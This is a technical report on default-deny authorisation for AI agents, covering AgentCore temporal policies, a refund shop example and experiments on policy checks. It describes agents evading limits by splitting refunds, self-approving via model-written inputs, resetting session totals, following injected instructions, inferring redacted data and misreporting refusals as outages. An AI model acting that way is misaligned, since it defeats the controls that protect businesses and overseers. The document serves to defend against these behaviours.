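| 20 | 67% |
| 50 | 36% |
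| 100 | 13% |

For a 20-call task to have a 95% chance of avoiding any false denials, the false-denial rate would have to be about 0.26% per call, or one call in 390.

It is unrealistic to assume that calls are denied independently, though, because Cedar's rules are deterministic. A missing permit for `get_order` blocks every order lookup but has no effect on tasks that don't need one. A login token without a role can make all of a user's calls fail. The model also often responds to a denial by retrying with other arguments, so one denial can lead to several more.

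If an average of 2% of calls are wrongly denied and each task makes 20 calls, a task has 0.4 false denials on average, however they cluster. If no task has more than one, 40% of tasks are affected. If they all fall on the same tasks, 2% of tasks lose all 20 calls. The share of affected tasks can lie anywhere between 2% and 40%, so a team should count affected tasks as well as refused calls. Some affected tasks will still succeed, because the agent may find another way to finish.

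### How temporal policies work

AgentCore's temporal policies, written in Dogwood, address both kinds of failure. They add a `when temporal` clause to Cedar's permit and forbid rules. The clause can use history from only one session, a series of requests that share an identifier. The application chooses the identifier and sends it in a header with each request. According to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, the gateway combines the identifier with the caller's authenticated identity, so two users who send the same identifier still have separate histories.

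The policy engine records up to three kinds of event for each call, which AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines.

| Event | When the engine records it | Fields a rule can use |
|---|---|---|
| `request` | The call comes up for authorisation | The tool's inputs |
| `response` | The tool returns successfully | The tool's inputs and outputs |
| `error` | The engine denies the call, or the tool fails | The tool's inputs |

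When a new call arrives, the engine searches the session's events to check whether the temporal condition holds. It then passes the result to Cedar as an extra context value, as InfoQ explains, and Cedar decides as usual.

Four operators cover the common cases. Here E, A and B stand for kinds of event, such as a completed approval.

- `formerly within 30m E` is true if E occurred at least once in the last 30 minutes.
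- `!A since within 30m B` is true if B occurred in the last 30 minutes and A has not occurred since.
- `count` gives the number of matching events in a window.
- `sum` adds up one of the tool's numerical inputs over the matching events.

The formula `formerly within w E` means that E(i) holds for some event i with τ − τᵢ ≤ w, where τ is the current time and τᵢ is the time of event i. AWS allows windows of up to 24 hours.

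### An approval rule for larger refunds

The shop wants to allow refunds between $500 and $1,000 if a supervisor has approved them. It adds a tool, `request_approval`, which sends the order number and amount to a supervisor and returns the answer. The new permit follows the pattern of AWS's examples:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___process_refund",
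  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount > 500 && context.input.amount <= 1000 }
when temporal {
  !AgentCore::Action::"Shop___process_refund"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.order: context.input.order
  }
  since within 30m AgentCore::Action::"Shop___request_approval"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.order: context.input.order,
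    input.amount: context.input.amount,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

If the agent tries to refund $650 on order 12345 without approval, no permit matches and the engine denies the call. The agent then calls `request_approval`, the supervisor agrees, and the engine records a response with `approved` set to true. The same refund now succeeds. A second $650 refund on that order fails because a refund has completed since the approval. If the rule used `formerly` instead of `since`, the agent could repeat the refund for half an hour.

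The fields a rule matches determine what the supervisor has approved. In AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a bank requires approval for refunds over $500, and the rule matches the charge but not the amount. A supervisor who means to approve a $600 refund would therefore also authorise a $2,500 one, the most the bank's other rule allows.

Who supplied the field also matters. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) has a rule for large trades that checks for the value "approved" in the approval tool's inputs. The model writes a tool's inputs, so an agent with access to that tool could approve its own trades. The shop's rule checks an output, which the tool supplies.

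The supervisor's answer has to come back through the support worker's session. If the supervisor logged in separately and called an approval tool on the same gateway, the engine would record the event in the supervisor's session, and the refund rule would never find it. For the same reason, `count` is a poor way to require two approvers. AWS notes that it counts events regardless of whether different people caused them.

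### A cumulative limit

An agent can avoid the approval rule by splitting the payment. Two refunds of $450 on the same order add up to $900, and each of them matches the older permit for amounts up to $500. The shop therefore adds a limit on the session's total:

```
forbid (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
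)
when temporal {
  exists (paid: Long).
    (sum refund for (refund: Long), (k: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"Shop___process_refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource, input.amount: refund
        } && tp(k)))) == paid
    && paid > 2000
};
```

The inner part collects the amount of every refund request in the last 24 hours, and `k` keeps two requests for the same amount separate. The total includes the current request. The engine allows four refunds of $450, which total $1,800. It refuses the fifth, which would bring the total to $2,250, so the agent has paid out $1,800 instead of $9,000.

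AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether refused requests count towards the total. According to the event definitions, a `request` event is recorded for each authorised request, but according to the guide to writing rules from plain language, denied attempts also count. If they do, one mistaken request for $5,000 uses up the whole allowance, and the session can pay no more refunds that day. A team can check on a test gateway by requesting a refund above the cap and then a small one.

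### Limits written as separate permits

AWS's tutorial on temporal policies shows how easily such rules can fail to limit anything. In its example, an agent trades for a bank's clients, and several of the bank's requirements appear as separate permits for `execute_trade`. One permit requires a market price from the last 30 seconds, another a session total below $60,000, and another an approval for trades of $25,000 or more. Under Cedar's decision rule, one matching permit is enough to allow a trade. An agent that has just fetched a price could therefore make a $500,000 trade without approval, although the tutorial's tables give denial as the expected result.

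Two rules have further faults. The $60,000 limit adds up a `cost` field from price lookups, so trades never increase the total. The other rule should stop trading after 15 minutes without contact from the adviser, but it permits trades only when there has been no recent contact.

Requirements that must all hold can go into one permit, but AWS allows only three temporal operators per policy, so the alternative is to write a separate forbid for each requirement. A limit in a permit guards against evaluation errors, as the overflow example showed, but only if every permit for that tool contains it. The shop now has two permits for refunds, so a single forbid is easier to maintain.

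Cedar Analysis does not support temporal conditions, so it can't check rules about sequences of calls. The practical substitute is to replay short sequences and compare each decision with the expected one.

### Session identifiers

AWS says that once an engine contains a temporal policy, requests without a session identifier fail with a validation error. It does not limit this statement to the tools that the policy mentions. A team that adds a refund cap before its programs send the session identifier header should therefore expect `get_order` calls to fail too, so the programs need to start sending the header first. The gateway also rejects identifiers that are longer than 128 characters or contain anything except letters, digits and hyphens.

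The reference documentation states twice that the gateway does not generate an identifier when the caller sends none. The tutorial says it does, but the reference documentation is the safer guide. If the tutorial were right, the result would be worse than an error, because every call would start with an empty history and no cap would ever take effect.

Adding or changing a temporal policy ends the engine's open temporal sessions. The next request in an old session fails with status 409, and the caller has to start a new session with no history. Repeating the failed call under a new identifier may not work, because the new session has no record of the approval or lookup the call depended on, so the agent has to repeat those steps too. Running totals also return to zero, so an agent that has already paid out $1,800 can pay out another $1,800 after an unrelated edit to the rules. Changing rules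 when few tasks are running reduces both problems.

Callers can reset the total by starting a new session. Four $450 refunds in each of five sessions bring the shop back to twenty refunds and $9,000. AWS therefore describes its session limits as unsuitable for stopping a determined caller. The shop's application should generate the session identifier, and neither the model nor the user should be able to change it.

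AWS recommends starting a new session for each conversation, or using a stable identifier for each user when a limit has to hold across conversations. A stable identifier makes a daily refund cap possible, but it also puts a user's unrelated tasks in the same session. If a rule forbids external email after the agent has read private data, one lookup in the morning could block external email until the next day. Sharing a session can also slow down parallel work, because AWS allows only one authorisation request at a time in each session.

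A separate AgentCore feature caps each user's requests, model tokens and connection time per second or per minute, according to AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*. The feature would slow a runaway loop, but it cannot track total dollars over a day, so a firm daily limit on refunds belongs in the payment system.

A gateway needs to authenticate callers to keep their sessions separate. Otherwise, everyone who sends the same session identifier shares one history, so an approval obtained by one person could allow a refund for another.

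### Attempts, outcomes and parallel calls

A rule that requires a response from an earlier call works only if that call was permitted. If the shop requires a completed `get_order` before any refund but has no permit for `get_order`, the engine records each lookup as an error, and the refund rule never matches. The denial is for `process_refund`, so it is easy to change the refund permit, even though it looks correct, instead of adding one for `get_order`.

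Timing can also cause a denial. The engine records a response shortly after the tool finishes. If the agent sends a lookup and a refund together, the refund may reach the engine before the lookup's response is on record, and the engine then denies the refund. AWS advises waiting for the first result before sending the dependent call.

Rules that restrict an action based on earlier responses have the opposite problem and can allow too much. InfoQ describes an example from AWS in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that sums responses allows all three because there are no responses yet, while a rule that sums requests refuses the third. The one-time approval above has a similar weakness. It checks whether an earlier refund has completed, so two $650 refunds sent at once could both use it. The agent's program should send refunds one at a time, and the payment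 system should reject duplicates.

Matching on requests is not always the right choice, because the history already includes the current call's request. AWS's example of a cool-down period forbids a transfer if another one completed in the last minute. If it matched requests instead, every transfer would block itself. In a permit, the same mistake makes the condition useless, because the current request satisfies a requirement for an earlier request to the same tool.

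| Purpose of the rule | Event to match | What goes wrong with the other one |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on number or total | `request` | Parallel calls exceed the cap |
| Required earlier step | `response` | A failed attempt satisfies the rule |
| Cool-down or one-time approval | `response` | The call blocks itself |

Rules that count calls are also prone to off-by-one errors. A forbid rule with `n > 3` allows three calls and blocks the fourth, while one with `n >= 3` blocks the third.

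Retries cause errors whether a rule sums requests or responses. Suppose the payment service times out after receiving a $450 refund request, and the agent tries again. The requests now total $900, although the customer may have received only $450, while the responses may still total zero even if both refunds went through. *Agenra* (2026) describes another rule language, which counts every admitted attempt against the quota even if its outcome is unknown. This wastes some of the quota but prevents the agent from exceeding it. The language's formal guarantees, too, assume that calls arrive one at a time.

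Payment services often detect duplicates by an identifier that stays the same when a program retries a request. Zhou and Zhang warn that this works less well for agents, because a model may respond to a timeout by splitting the payment or switching tools. The shop could derive the identifier from the order number, so the payment service can recognise a second refund even if the agent changes its approach.

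### Whose identity the rule checks after several hops

The shop's refund agent might ask a second agent to investigate an order. When the second agent calls the gateway, the rules could treat the caller as the member of staff, the second agent or the program that hosts it. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) explains that if every agent inherits the user's full authority, each has more than it needs, but an agent that acts only under its own service identity may be unable to finish the work.

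A service identity can also remove restrictions. If the second agent logs in with its own credentials, its token has no role, so the shop's forbid rule for trainees no longer matches. A trainee can then get a $450 refund by asking the agent for it.

Token exchange keeps both the user's and the agent's identities. The agent presents the user's token to the login service and receives a new one, with the user in a field called `sub` and the agent in `act`. Each further agent adds a level inside `act`. According to *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026), the most common configuration mistake is checking the original token for the wrong intended recipient. That token is addressed to the agent's application, so checking for the gateway's name is wrong.

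This is easiest when one organisation controls the login service and every gateway. *AI Identity* (2026) reported in April that no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain of agents trace authority back to the original person.

AgentCore carries the session identifier and the original caller's identity in its workload access token. AWS signs the token, so an agent in the middle of the chain cannot alter either one. Temporal rules still apply to the original user's session after a request passes from the gateway to an agent and back. AWS describes the mechanism in terms of sessions, so a team whose ordinary Cedar rules depend on a role should test whether that role is still present after the second hop.

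The chain has to stay within one AWS account and region. If it passes through other infrastructure, such as a third-party gateway or a Kubernetes cluster, the team must write code to forward the token. If the history is lost, caps allow too much spending because earlier spending isn't counted, and rules with prerequisites block calls that had the required approvals.

Splitting tools across gateways may break sequence rules even when the session carries over. AWS requires every temporal condition to include `eventResource: resource`, which limits the match to events on the same gateway as the current call. Putting lookups behind their own gateway would keep them running during a policy failure, but a rule on the refund gateway could not then require a lookup before a refund.

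Knowing who is in the chain does not reduce what each agent may do. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, describe a prototype that rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack on delegated requests. The remaining test showed that the prototype did not narrow authority as one agent passed it to the next. The prototype also relied on a shared key for its evidence of authority, so any agent holding that key could rewrite the evidence.

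Muruaga proposes narrowing the scope at every hop. A scope consists of permitted resources R, action types A, data classes D and forbidden combinations X. When one agent delegates to another, the system combines the delegating agent's scope with that of the recipient's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Suppose the refund agent may look up orders, issue refunds and send email, and it delegates to an investigator whose role covers orders and stock levels. The investigator can then only look up orders, because that is the only permission they share. Prohibitions carry over with each delegation, so no agent can remove one by delegating.

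Narrowing permissions at each delegation is not enough to enforce a spending limit. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent authorised to buy one item that delegates to two others, each allowed to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. To prevent this, the system has to check the shared allowance and reserve part of it in a single step before each purchase, so that two agents cannot claim the same remainder. AWS plans rules for handoffs and locks between agents, but Dogwood launched without them.

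### Rules on data flow

Temporal rules can check the order of calls and the values in named fields, but they cannot track how information passes through the model. AWS suggests forbidding external messages once an agent has read a patient's chart. In the shop, the equivalent rule would stop the agent from emailing a customer after looking up their order, which is when it usually needs to send an email. A more precise rule permits `send_email` only if the address matches one that `get_order` returned. But an agent that has looked up two orders could still send one customer's details to the other.

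Data-flow rules attach labels to information. Zhou and Zhang's survey covers two such systems. CaMeL separates planning from data processing, tracks which values depend on which, and checks its policies at each tool call. Fides tracks labels for confidentiality and trustworthiness throughout the agent's work. With labels, the shop could stop the agent from emailing one customer's details to another, while still letting it send anyone the shop's opening hours.

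Labels alone do not limit quantities, so an agent could issue twenty refunds when only one is due, each using the correct order's data. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) judged that CaMeL would miss breaches of a cumulative limit and that Fides could catch them. They based this on the published designs, giving each the benefit of the doubt, and did not run the systems.

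Other designs combine features of both approaches. Tiffany and colleagues' Sapien, a policy engine from Google, generates a new policy for each task from the user's request, before the agent reads anything untrusted. The policy specifies which sequences of calls are allowed and can compare an argument with an earlier result. For example, it can require a payment to match a transaction the agent has read. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), tracks how events depend on one another across several agents.

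| Approach | What the decision depends on | What it cannot express or control |
|---|---|---|
| Single-call rules in Cedar | The current call | Totals, order of steps, earlier results |
| Temporal policies in Dogwood | Events in one session | Totals across sessions; whether text contains private data in other words |
| Muruaga's forbidden combinations | Types of action already taken | Whether the arguments of a single call are right; any combination nobody listed |
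| Tiffany and colleagues' task policies | Permitted sequences and earlier results | Whether the agent finishes; leaks through timing or the order of permitted calls |
| FORGE | Events and their dependencies | Time limits, unless the author handles timestamps by hand |
| Data-flow labels | Where each value came from | Quantities, unless the system also keeps totals |

Listing forbidden combinations takes a lot of work because even twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Muruaga reduces the number of combinations by grouping tools into types of action, and proves that no permitted sequence can produce a forbidden combination. The proof assumes that the list is complete and that decisions are made one at a time.

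All of these approaches miss one kind of leak. Pandey and colleagues describe an assistant that is allowed to tell coworkers when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The assistant offers ten o'clock if a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and eleven if it is a confidential interview. Both times are free in both cases, so each offer is legitimate, but the choice between them reveals why the user is busy. The leak is visible only when two runs are compared, so a monitor that checks one run at a time and never blocks a legitimate offer cannot detect it, however good the monitor's model is.

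A team can compare runs afterwards or accept false alarms. It can also prevent the leak by giving the component that writes the offer only a list of free and busy times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such leak in 80 trials, so a team deploying its first rules has more to gain from getting its caps and approvals right.

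## Controlled experiments: what enforcement prevents and what it costs

Researchers measure the effect of a policy check by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without it. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, such checks stopped most attacks and nearly all the data leaks the researchers looked for. The effect on ordinary work ranged from a large loss to a large gain, depending mainly on whether the system only refused calls or also helped the agent continue.

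### How four systems reach a decision

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a default-deny check whose rules apply to a single task. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes rules that name the tools the task needs and the arguments they may take. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules. If a solver finds that these allow nothing the old rules didn't, the system adopts them automatically. Otherwise, somebody has to approve them.

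For example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. This change needs approval. If an attacker's message leads the model to propose forwarding the inbox to a stranger, that needs approval too.

In the main tests, the researchers approved every proposal automatically to imitate a careless user. Attacks still rarely succeeded, so human review cannot explain the result. Most of the protection came from the narrow starting rules. When the researchers froze these rules for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 39.9% with no defence.

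*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) also uses a model to write rules for each task, but its rules track where a tool call's arguments came from. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill, the rule can require the recipient to come from the bill file the user named, and allow only one payment. An ordinary program then checks each call's tool, sensitive arguments, place in the task and remaining uses. When the agent needs a tool that the rules omit, a second model decides whether to add the permission. Its input includes the user's request and the kind of call, but not the account number or address an attacker may have supplied.

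The third system uses Cedar rules written in advance. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) placed a proxy between agents and simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, products for tracking work and support requests. The proxy can refuse a call, narrow a query before passing it on, and remove records, fields or pieces of text from the reply. The researchers counted a failure when protected data reached the model, when the final answer contained an exact protected value, or when a forbidden change took effect.

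*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) helps to show how much guidance contributes, although its system is not default-deny. A model turns a company's customer-service policy into a flowchart. Before each reply to the customer, another model call finds the first unfinished step and gives the agent its next instruction. If the agent attempts a change too early, the system removes the tool call and sends a correction. It does this only once per customer message, so the call goes through if the agent immediately repeats it. The system also lets the agent continue if the checking model fails.

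| Experiment | Benchmark and agent's model | Who wrote the rules | Attacks or violations, without → with the check | Tasks completed, without → with the check | Added time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo; GPT-4o | GPT-4o, for each task | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same | Extra model calls; 6% of rule updates would need approval |
| Li and colleagues | AgentDojo; Qwen3-max | GPT-4.1-mini, for each task | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 1.63 times the running time |
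| Millstone and colleagues | Simulated Jira and ServiceNow; Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini | The researchers, in advance | 57.6% → 0.2% | 79.1% → 60.9% | No extra model calls; delay not measured |
| Kang and colleagues | τ²-bench; GPT 5.4 | GPT 5.4, in advance, with a check by the researchers | 20.0% → 8.7% | 42% → 62% | 5.5 to 5.8 times the running time; $0.34 to $0.56 per task |

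Only the figures before and after the arrow in the same row are comparable. AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. Even its two undefended rates differ, because the researchers used different models and attacks. The violations in the Jira and ServiceNow tests include leaks that happened without an attacker. τ²-bench simulates customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company, and its completion figures count a task only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. Its attack figures come from 20 airline tasks in which customers made false claims to get forbidden changes.

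The benefit also depends on the model. Shi and colleagues found that only 6.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 with no defence, and their check reduced this to 0.5%. The proportional improvement is roughly the same as for GPT-4o, but the check prevents about six successful attacks in every hundred attempts instead of 39. Using a more resistant model does not similarly reduce the risk of blocking legitimate work.

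A team with standing rules, like the shop's, should expect less protection than the first two rows suggest. Rules written for one task can leave out `send_email` if that task doesn't need it, but the shop's rules have to cover every task its staff might request.

Longer attacks were harder to stop. On AgentLAB, a benchmark in which attackers spread their instructions over several records, Li and colleagues reduced attack success with Qwen3-max from 76.3% to 29.4%. By the time the agent proposed the harmful step, it could look like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewing model sometimes granted overly broad permissions.

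### Which gains come from refusing calls

Li and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time, which separates the effect of fixed default-deny rules from that of the other features. They ran Llama 3.3 70B on the Agent Security Bench benchmark, with attacks that included planted text and false memories from earlier tasks.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Running time |
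|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% | 1.0× |
| Fixed rules, with no permissions added during the task | 4.8% | 35.8% | 1.5× |
| Full system | 5.1% | 44.3% | 1.8× |
| Full system without the checks on arguments | 24.0% | 45.0% | 1.7× |
| No rules; a model judges every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 3.6× |

Fixed rules gave all the protection, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no defence. Letting a second model add missing permissions raised completion by 8.5 percentage points and hardly changed the attack rate. This is the clearest measurement of how much an incomplete permission list reduces task completion, although a model wrote this list without having seen the task run.

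Enforcement was much weaker when it checked only the names of tools and not their arguments. Nearly a quarter of attacks then succeeded, because an attacker could keep the expected payment tool and change the recipient.

Shi and colleagues found no such loss when they froze their initial rules, probably because on AgentDojo they had already permitted every harmless read-only tool for all tasks. An agent could look things up even if the model that wrote the rules had not foreseen the need. For a first deployment, this suggests permitting lookups generously where they expose no personal data, and concentrating on tools that change something or send data out.

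#### Refusing calls and removing data

Most of the improvement from the proxy for Jira and ServiceNow came from removing data from replies. Millstone and colleagues added the proxy's features in stages, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with written data-handling rules in its prompt. With the prompt alone, 38.1% of runs had no violation. This rose to 46.7% when the proxy could allow or refuse calls, narrow queries and filter out whole records. It rose to 69.4% when the proxy also removed fields, to 88.6% when it also hid further values and restricted which fields the agent could change, and to 100% when it also masked secrets inside free text.

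The controls closest to a plain Cedar gateway supplied less than nine of the 62 points gained, because most of the tasks involved a record that the agent was allowed to open but that contained something it should not see. A rule that only allows or denies the call cannot handle that case well. A team with similar data needs a redacting interceptor, or tools that return less data, as well as Cedar rules.

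Prompt instructions mostly affected what the agent disclosed in its final answers. Across the four models, they reduced exact disclosures in those answers from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of runs, compared with 55.1% without the instructions. Having a second model review answers before users saw them was too late to prevent exposure or undo a change, and 58.6% of runs with this review contained a violation.

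The drop in completed tasks from 79.1% to 60.9% overstates the harm, because the scoring counted twelve of the 71 tasks as work to complete when the rules were supposed to refuse ten of them and hold the other two for approval. If the unprotected agents completed those twelve at their average rate, those tasks account for about 13 of the 18 percentage points lost. The rest of the drop may include legitimate work that the rules blocked, but only five tasks were supposed to pass through unchanged, too few to estimate how often such rules block ordinary work.

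Removing a value did not always keep it secret. In four runs, the agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another, it searched for parts of a hidden address and reported how many records matched each part.

#### Blocking and guidance

Kang and colleagues compared several kinds of check on the same 50 airline tasks. Some tasks required the agent to refuse a forbidden change, and the others required it to complete a permitted one. These are average success rates for a single attempt.

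| Check | What the agent receives | Forbidden changes handled correctly | Permitted changes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 87% | 43% |
| ToolGuard | A block from fixed program code | 97% | 21% |
| PolicyGuard | A block, with advice on what is missing | 100% | 44% |
| PolicyGuide | Advice before each reply, and a correction if needed | 98% | 59% |

ToolGuard prevented more forbidden changes but halved the completion of permitted ones. PolicyGuard prevented slightly more forbidden changes without reducing the completion of permitted ones. PolicyGuard's advice is a plausible reason for the difference, but it also uses a model that reads the whole conversation, so better decisions may explain part of it.

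On the phone company's tasks, guidance accounted for nearly all the improvement. The share of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts was 19% with no check, 20% with PolicyGuard and 61% with PolicyGuide. In many of these tasks, the agent leads a customer through repairs in a set order, such as turning off airplane mode and then testing the connection. The agent can get the order wrong without making any call that a gateway could block.

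Putting the flowchart in the agent's prompt did not by itself help the agent complete permitted changes in any of the three businesses. In the shop, it lowered overall success from 58% to 35%. The benefit depended on a separate component that tracked progress, and that component made each conversation more than five times as long.

### What agents do after a refusal

After a refusal, an agent may retry the call, meet the missing requirement, ask a person, stop, or carry on as if nothing had happened. *LEANGUARD* (2026) provides the best test of how the refusal message affects this, comparing bare denials with denials from the same guard that explained what was missing. Across five models, explanations reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, tried each forbidden action an average of 1.9 times with bare denials and 1.4 times with explanations.

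Agents also recovered from denials more often, meeting the missing requirement and successfully repeating the call for 9.1% of denied actions instead of 5.5%. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations therefore prevented many useless calls but helped agents complete few additional tasks. Some of the denied actions presumably should never have been completed, so a recovery rate near 100% would not be the goal.

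A clear refusal message does not always help a model correct its call. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes refusals that named the exact fields missing from a call. One model still resent the same faulty call four times, and another tried four more wrong versions. The paper attributes this to the failed call staying in the conversation, where the model tends to copy it. These calls were malformed rather than forbidden, but a gateway's denials also stay in the conversation, so it is sensible for the agent's program to stop after two identical denials, whatever the message was.

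*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) found that agents also respond differently to the same message depending on whether it appears in the tool's result, in a note from the surrounding program, or in a new user message. When a temporary fault appeared only in the tool's result, five of six small and medium-sized open models retried in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. Developers cannot assume that agents will retry too much, because some give up on a call that would have worked the second time.

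Agents complied more reliably when a refusal was explicit and came from someone with obvious authority. In 268 episodes of *DelegationBench* (2026), a model asked to do something and the user refused. No model went ahead, which puts the true rate of proceeding after a refusal below about 1.4% for those tasks. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested agents with working credentials on a server whose login notice barred AI agents. Claude Code agents stopped even when their instructions said that the owner had authorised the job. Neither study included an attacker urging the agent to continue, so both probably show agents at their most obedient.

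The worst response for the user is a confident answer without evidence. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions that the available documents could not answer, and a search tool that refused and explained why. With this tool, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 83.7% of the time on average, up from 24.4% with an ordinary search tool. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 declined only 3.2% of the time, up from 1.4%. The tool refused because information was missing, not because the agent lacked permission, but the result is a reason not to assume that a stronger model will report a failed lookup. The shop should compare what its agent tells customers with the payment system's records.

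### Bare error codes and remote gateways

*Secure Agents* uses an invented office scenario to argue that authorisation belongs inside the agent's own program. An employee asks an agent to cancel a contract worth more than $10,000, which requires a manager's approval. A remote policy server refuses the call with HTTP status 403 and no explanation. The agent takes this for a technical fault, tries three times and tells the employee that the procurement system is down, so the employee reports an outage that never happened.

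The article's remedy is a hook, a function that runs after the model chooses a tool but before the tool is called. Because the hook is part of the agent's program, it can return a reason for blocking the call, which the model receives as the tool's reply. The author tested this with Cedar rules in two agent toolkits.

Agents waste calls when a denial gives no reason, and the *LEANGUARD* results support this. But that doesn't justify using a hook instead of a remote server, because a remote server can return a written explanation as easily as a status code, as AgentCore's gateway does. A hook also covers only the agents whose developers install it, as with Strands Agents.

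The article's tests show that a hook does not always give a useful reason for a refusal. For a high-value cancellation without approval, the case in the story, the hook returned only "no permit matched". That message would have shown the agent that a policy had refused the request, so the agent might not have reported an outage. But the message did not include the fact that a manager could approve the cancellation.

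This weakness comes from default-deny itself. The engine can identify a forbid rule that blocks a call, but when a call is denied because no permit rule matches, there is no rule to identify. The hook's response to a cancellation outside business hours was much better because the policy included a forbid rule called `forbid_after_hours_without_emergency`.

The shop can do the same for refusals it expects. For example, it could add a forbid named `large_refund_needs_supervisor_approval` for refunds above $500 without approval. No permit allows those refunds anyway, so the forbid changes no decision, but the agent can see from its name that it needs a supervisor's approval. Alternatively, the program that runs the agent can translate the gateway's reply into advice before the model sees it.

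#### Writing the message

A good message depends on whether anything could make the call permissible. In *Authorization Closure Graph*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system with three possible answers: go ahead, stop, or obtain what is missing. In one example, a user has set a $100 limit for a flight and the fare is now $120. The system asks the user to raise the limit for that passenger and leaves other passengers' approvals unchanged. If a business rule forbids the booking, the system does not ask, because the user cannot change the rule.

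The system also avoids asking for more than it needs. Let M be the set of missing items, and write m′ ≺ m if obtaining m′ automatically supplies m. The system requests only

F = {m ∈ M : there is no m′ ∈ M with m′ ≺ m}

If a refund lacks an order record, the price and a supervisor's approval, F contains only the record and the approval, because the order record includes the price. The researchers found that the whole system made agents' actions safer and raised task success across three models on airline and retail tasks.

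Applied to the shop, this distinction gives messages such as these:

| Why the call failed | Message to the agent |
|---|---|
| A trainee asked for a refund | Trainees cannot issue refunds. No refund was made. Do not retry; tell the user to ask a colleague. |
| A supervisor has not approved a $650 refund | This refund needs a supervisor's approval. No refund was made. Call `request_approval` with the same order and amount. |
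| The agent has not looked up the order | Call `get_order` for this order first. No refund was made. |
| The gateway could not get a decision | The policy service is unavailable. No refund was made. Retry once after a minute, then report a technical fault. |

Each message states that no refund took place, to make the agent less likely to falsely report success. Nobody has tested this wording, so the shop should try it with its own model. Messages should name the permitted next step and avoid broadly inviting the agent to try something else, since it may otherwise look for another way to reach the refused goal.

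Detailed denial messages could help an attacker who controls an agent map the rules. The proxy that Millstone and colleagues built returns only a failure, without rule names or reasons. Withholding the reason matters more when the reason itself is sensitive, such as the existence of a confidential record. The shop's staff probably already know its approval limit, so a helpful message about it does little harm. For sensitive tools, the shop can give the agent a short instruction and keep the full reason in a log that only administrators can read.

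### What the experiments leave out

All four main experiments start from a working system, in which the component that makes decisions has the permissions it needs, the rules load correctly, and the set of tools does not change. Millstone and colleagues began their benchmark only after the proxy had passed a series of tests. Kang and colleagues checked their flowcharts against the company policies, then froze them. This is good practice for measuring a design, but it excludes the faults that affect first deployments. None of the experiments includes a gateway whose execution role cannot query the policy engine, a rule with the wrong number of underscores, or a tool added after the rules were written.

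The simulated servers in the Jira and ServiceNow tests mishandled some queries that combined the agent's conditions with the proxy's. This setup fault affected 116 runs, and in 65 of them the server searched more widely than the rules allowed. Cedar's decisions were correct, and the fault was in the connection to the system behind it. Leaving those runs out barely changed the result, but they show that even when an engine has been tested, the service behind it may not apply its restrictions.

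The benchmarks also score each task separately and do not measure how long an outage lasts, how many people it affects or how long an administrator takes to find the cause. The attack and completion rates would not distinguish a missing permission that blocks every agent for an afternoon from a narrow rule that spoils one unusual task, although these are very different problems for a business.

### An experiment on first deployments

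A better test would study the people who set up the system. Researchers could give each team a copy of the same working agent, a written description of the job, the supplier's documentation, and a gateway with 20 tools and no policy engine. The gateway's execution role would lack the policy permissions. Each team would have two days to introduce default-deny rules.

Random assignment would create four groups. Half the teams would enforce their rules from the start, and the other half would first record decisions without enforcing them. Within each half, some agents would be told only that a request was denied, and others would also be told why. The researchers could then see whether recording decisions first and explaining denials each reduce mistakes, and whether one makes the other unnecessary.

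At the end, the researchers would run a hidden set of test sequences against each team's rules. Let W be the sequences that the job requires, B the ones that the rules should stop, and R the ones that the team's rules allow in full. The two main results would be

false denials = |W \ R| / |W|

excess permission = |B ∩ R| / |B|

B would include twenty $450 refunds in a row, and W would include a refund that depends on an order lookup. Reporting the two results separately matters because a team can get a perfect score on B by denying every action, or on W by allowing every action.

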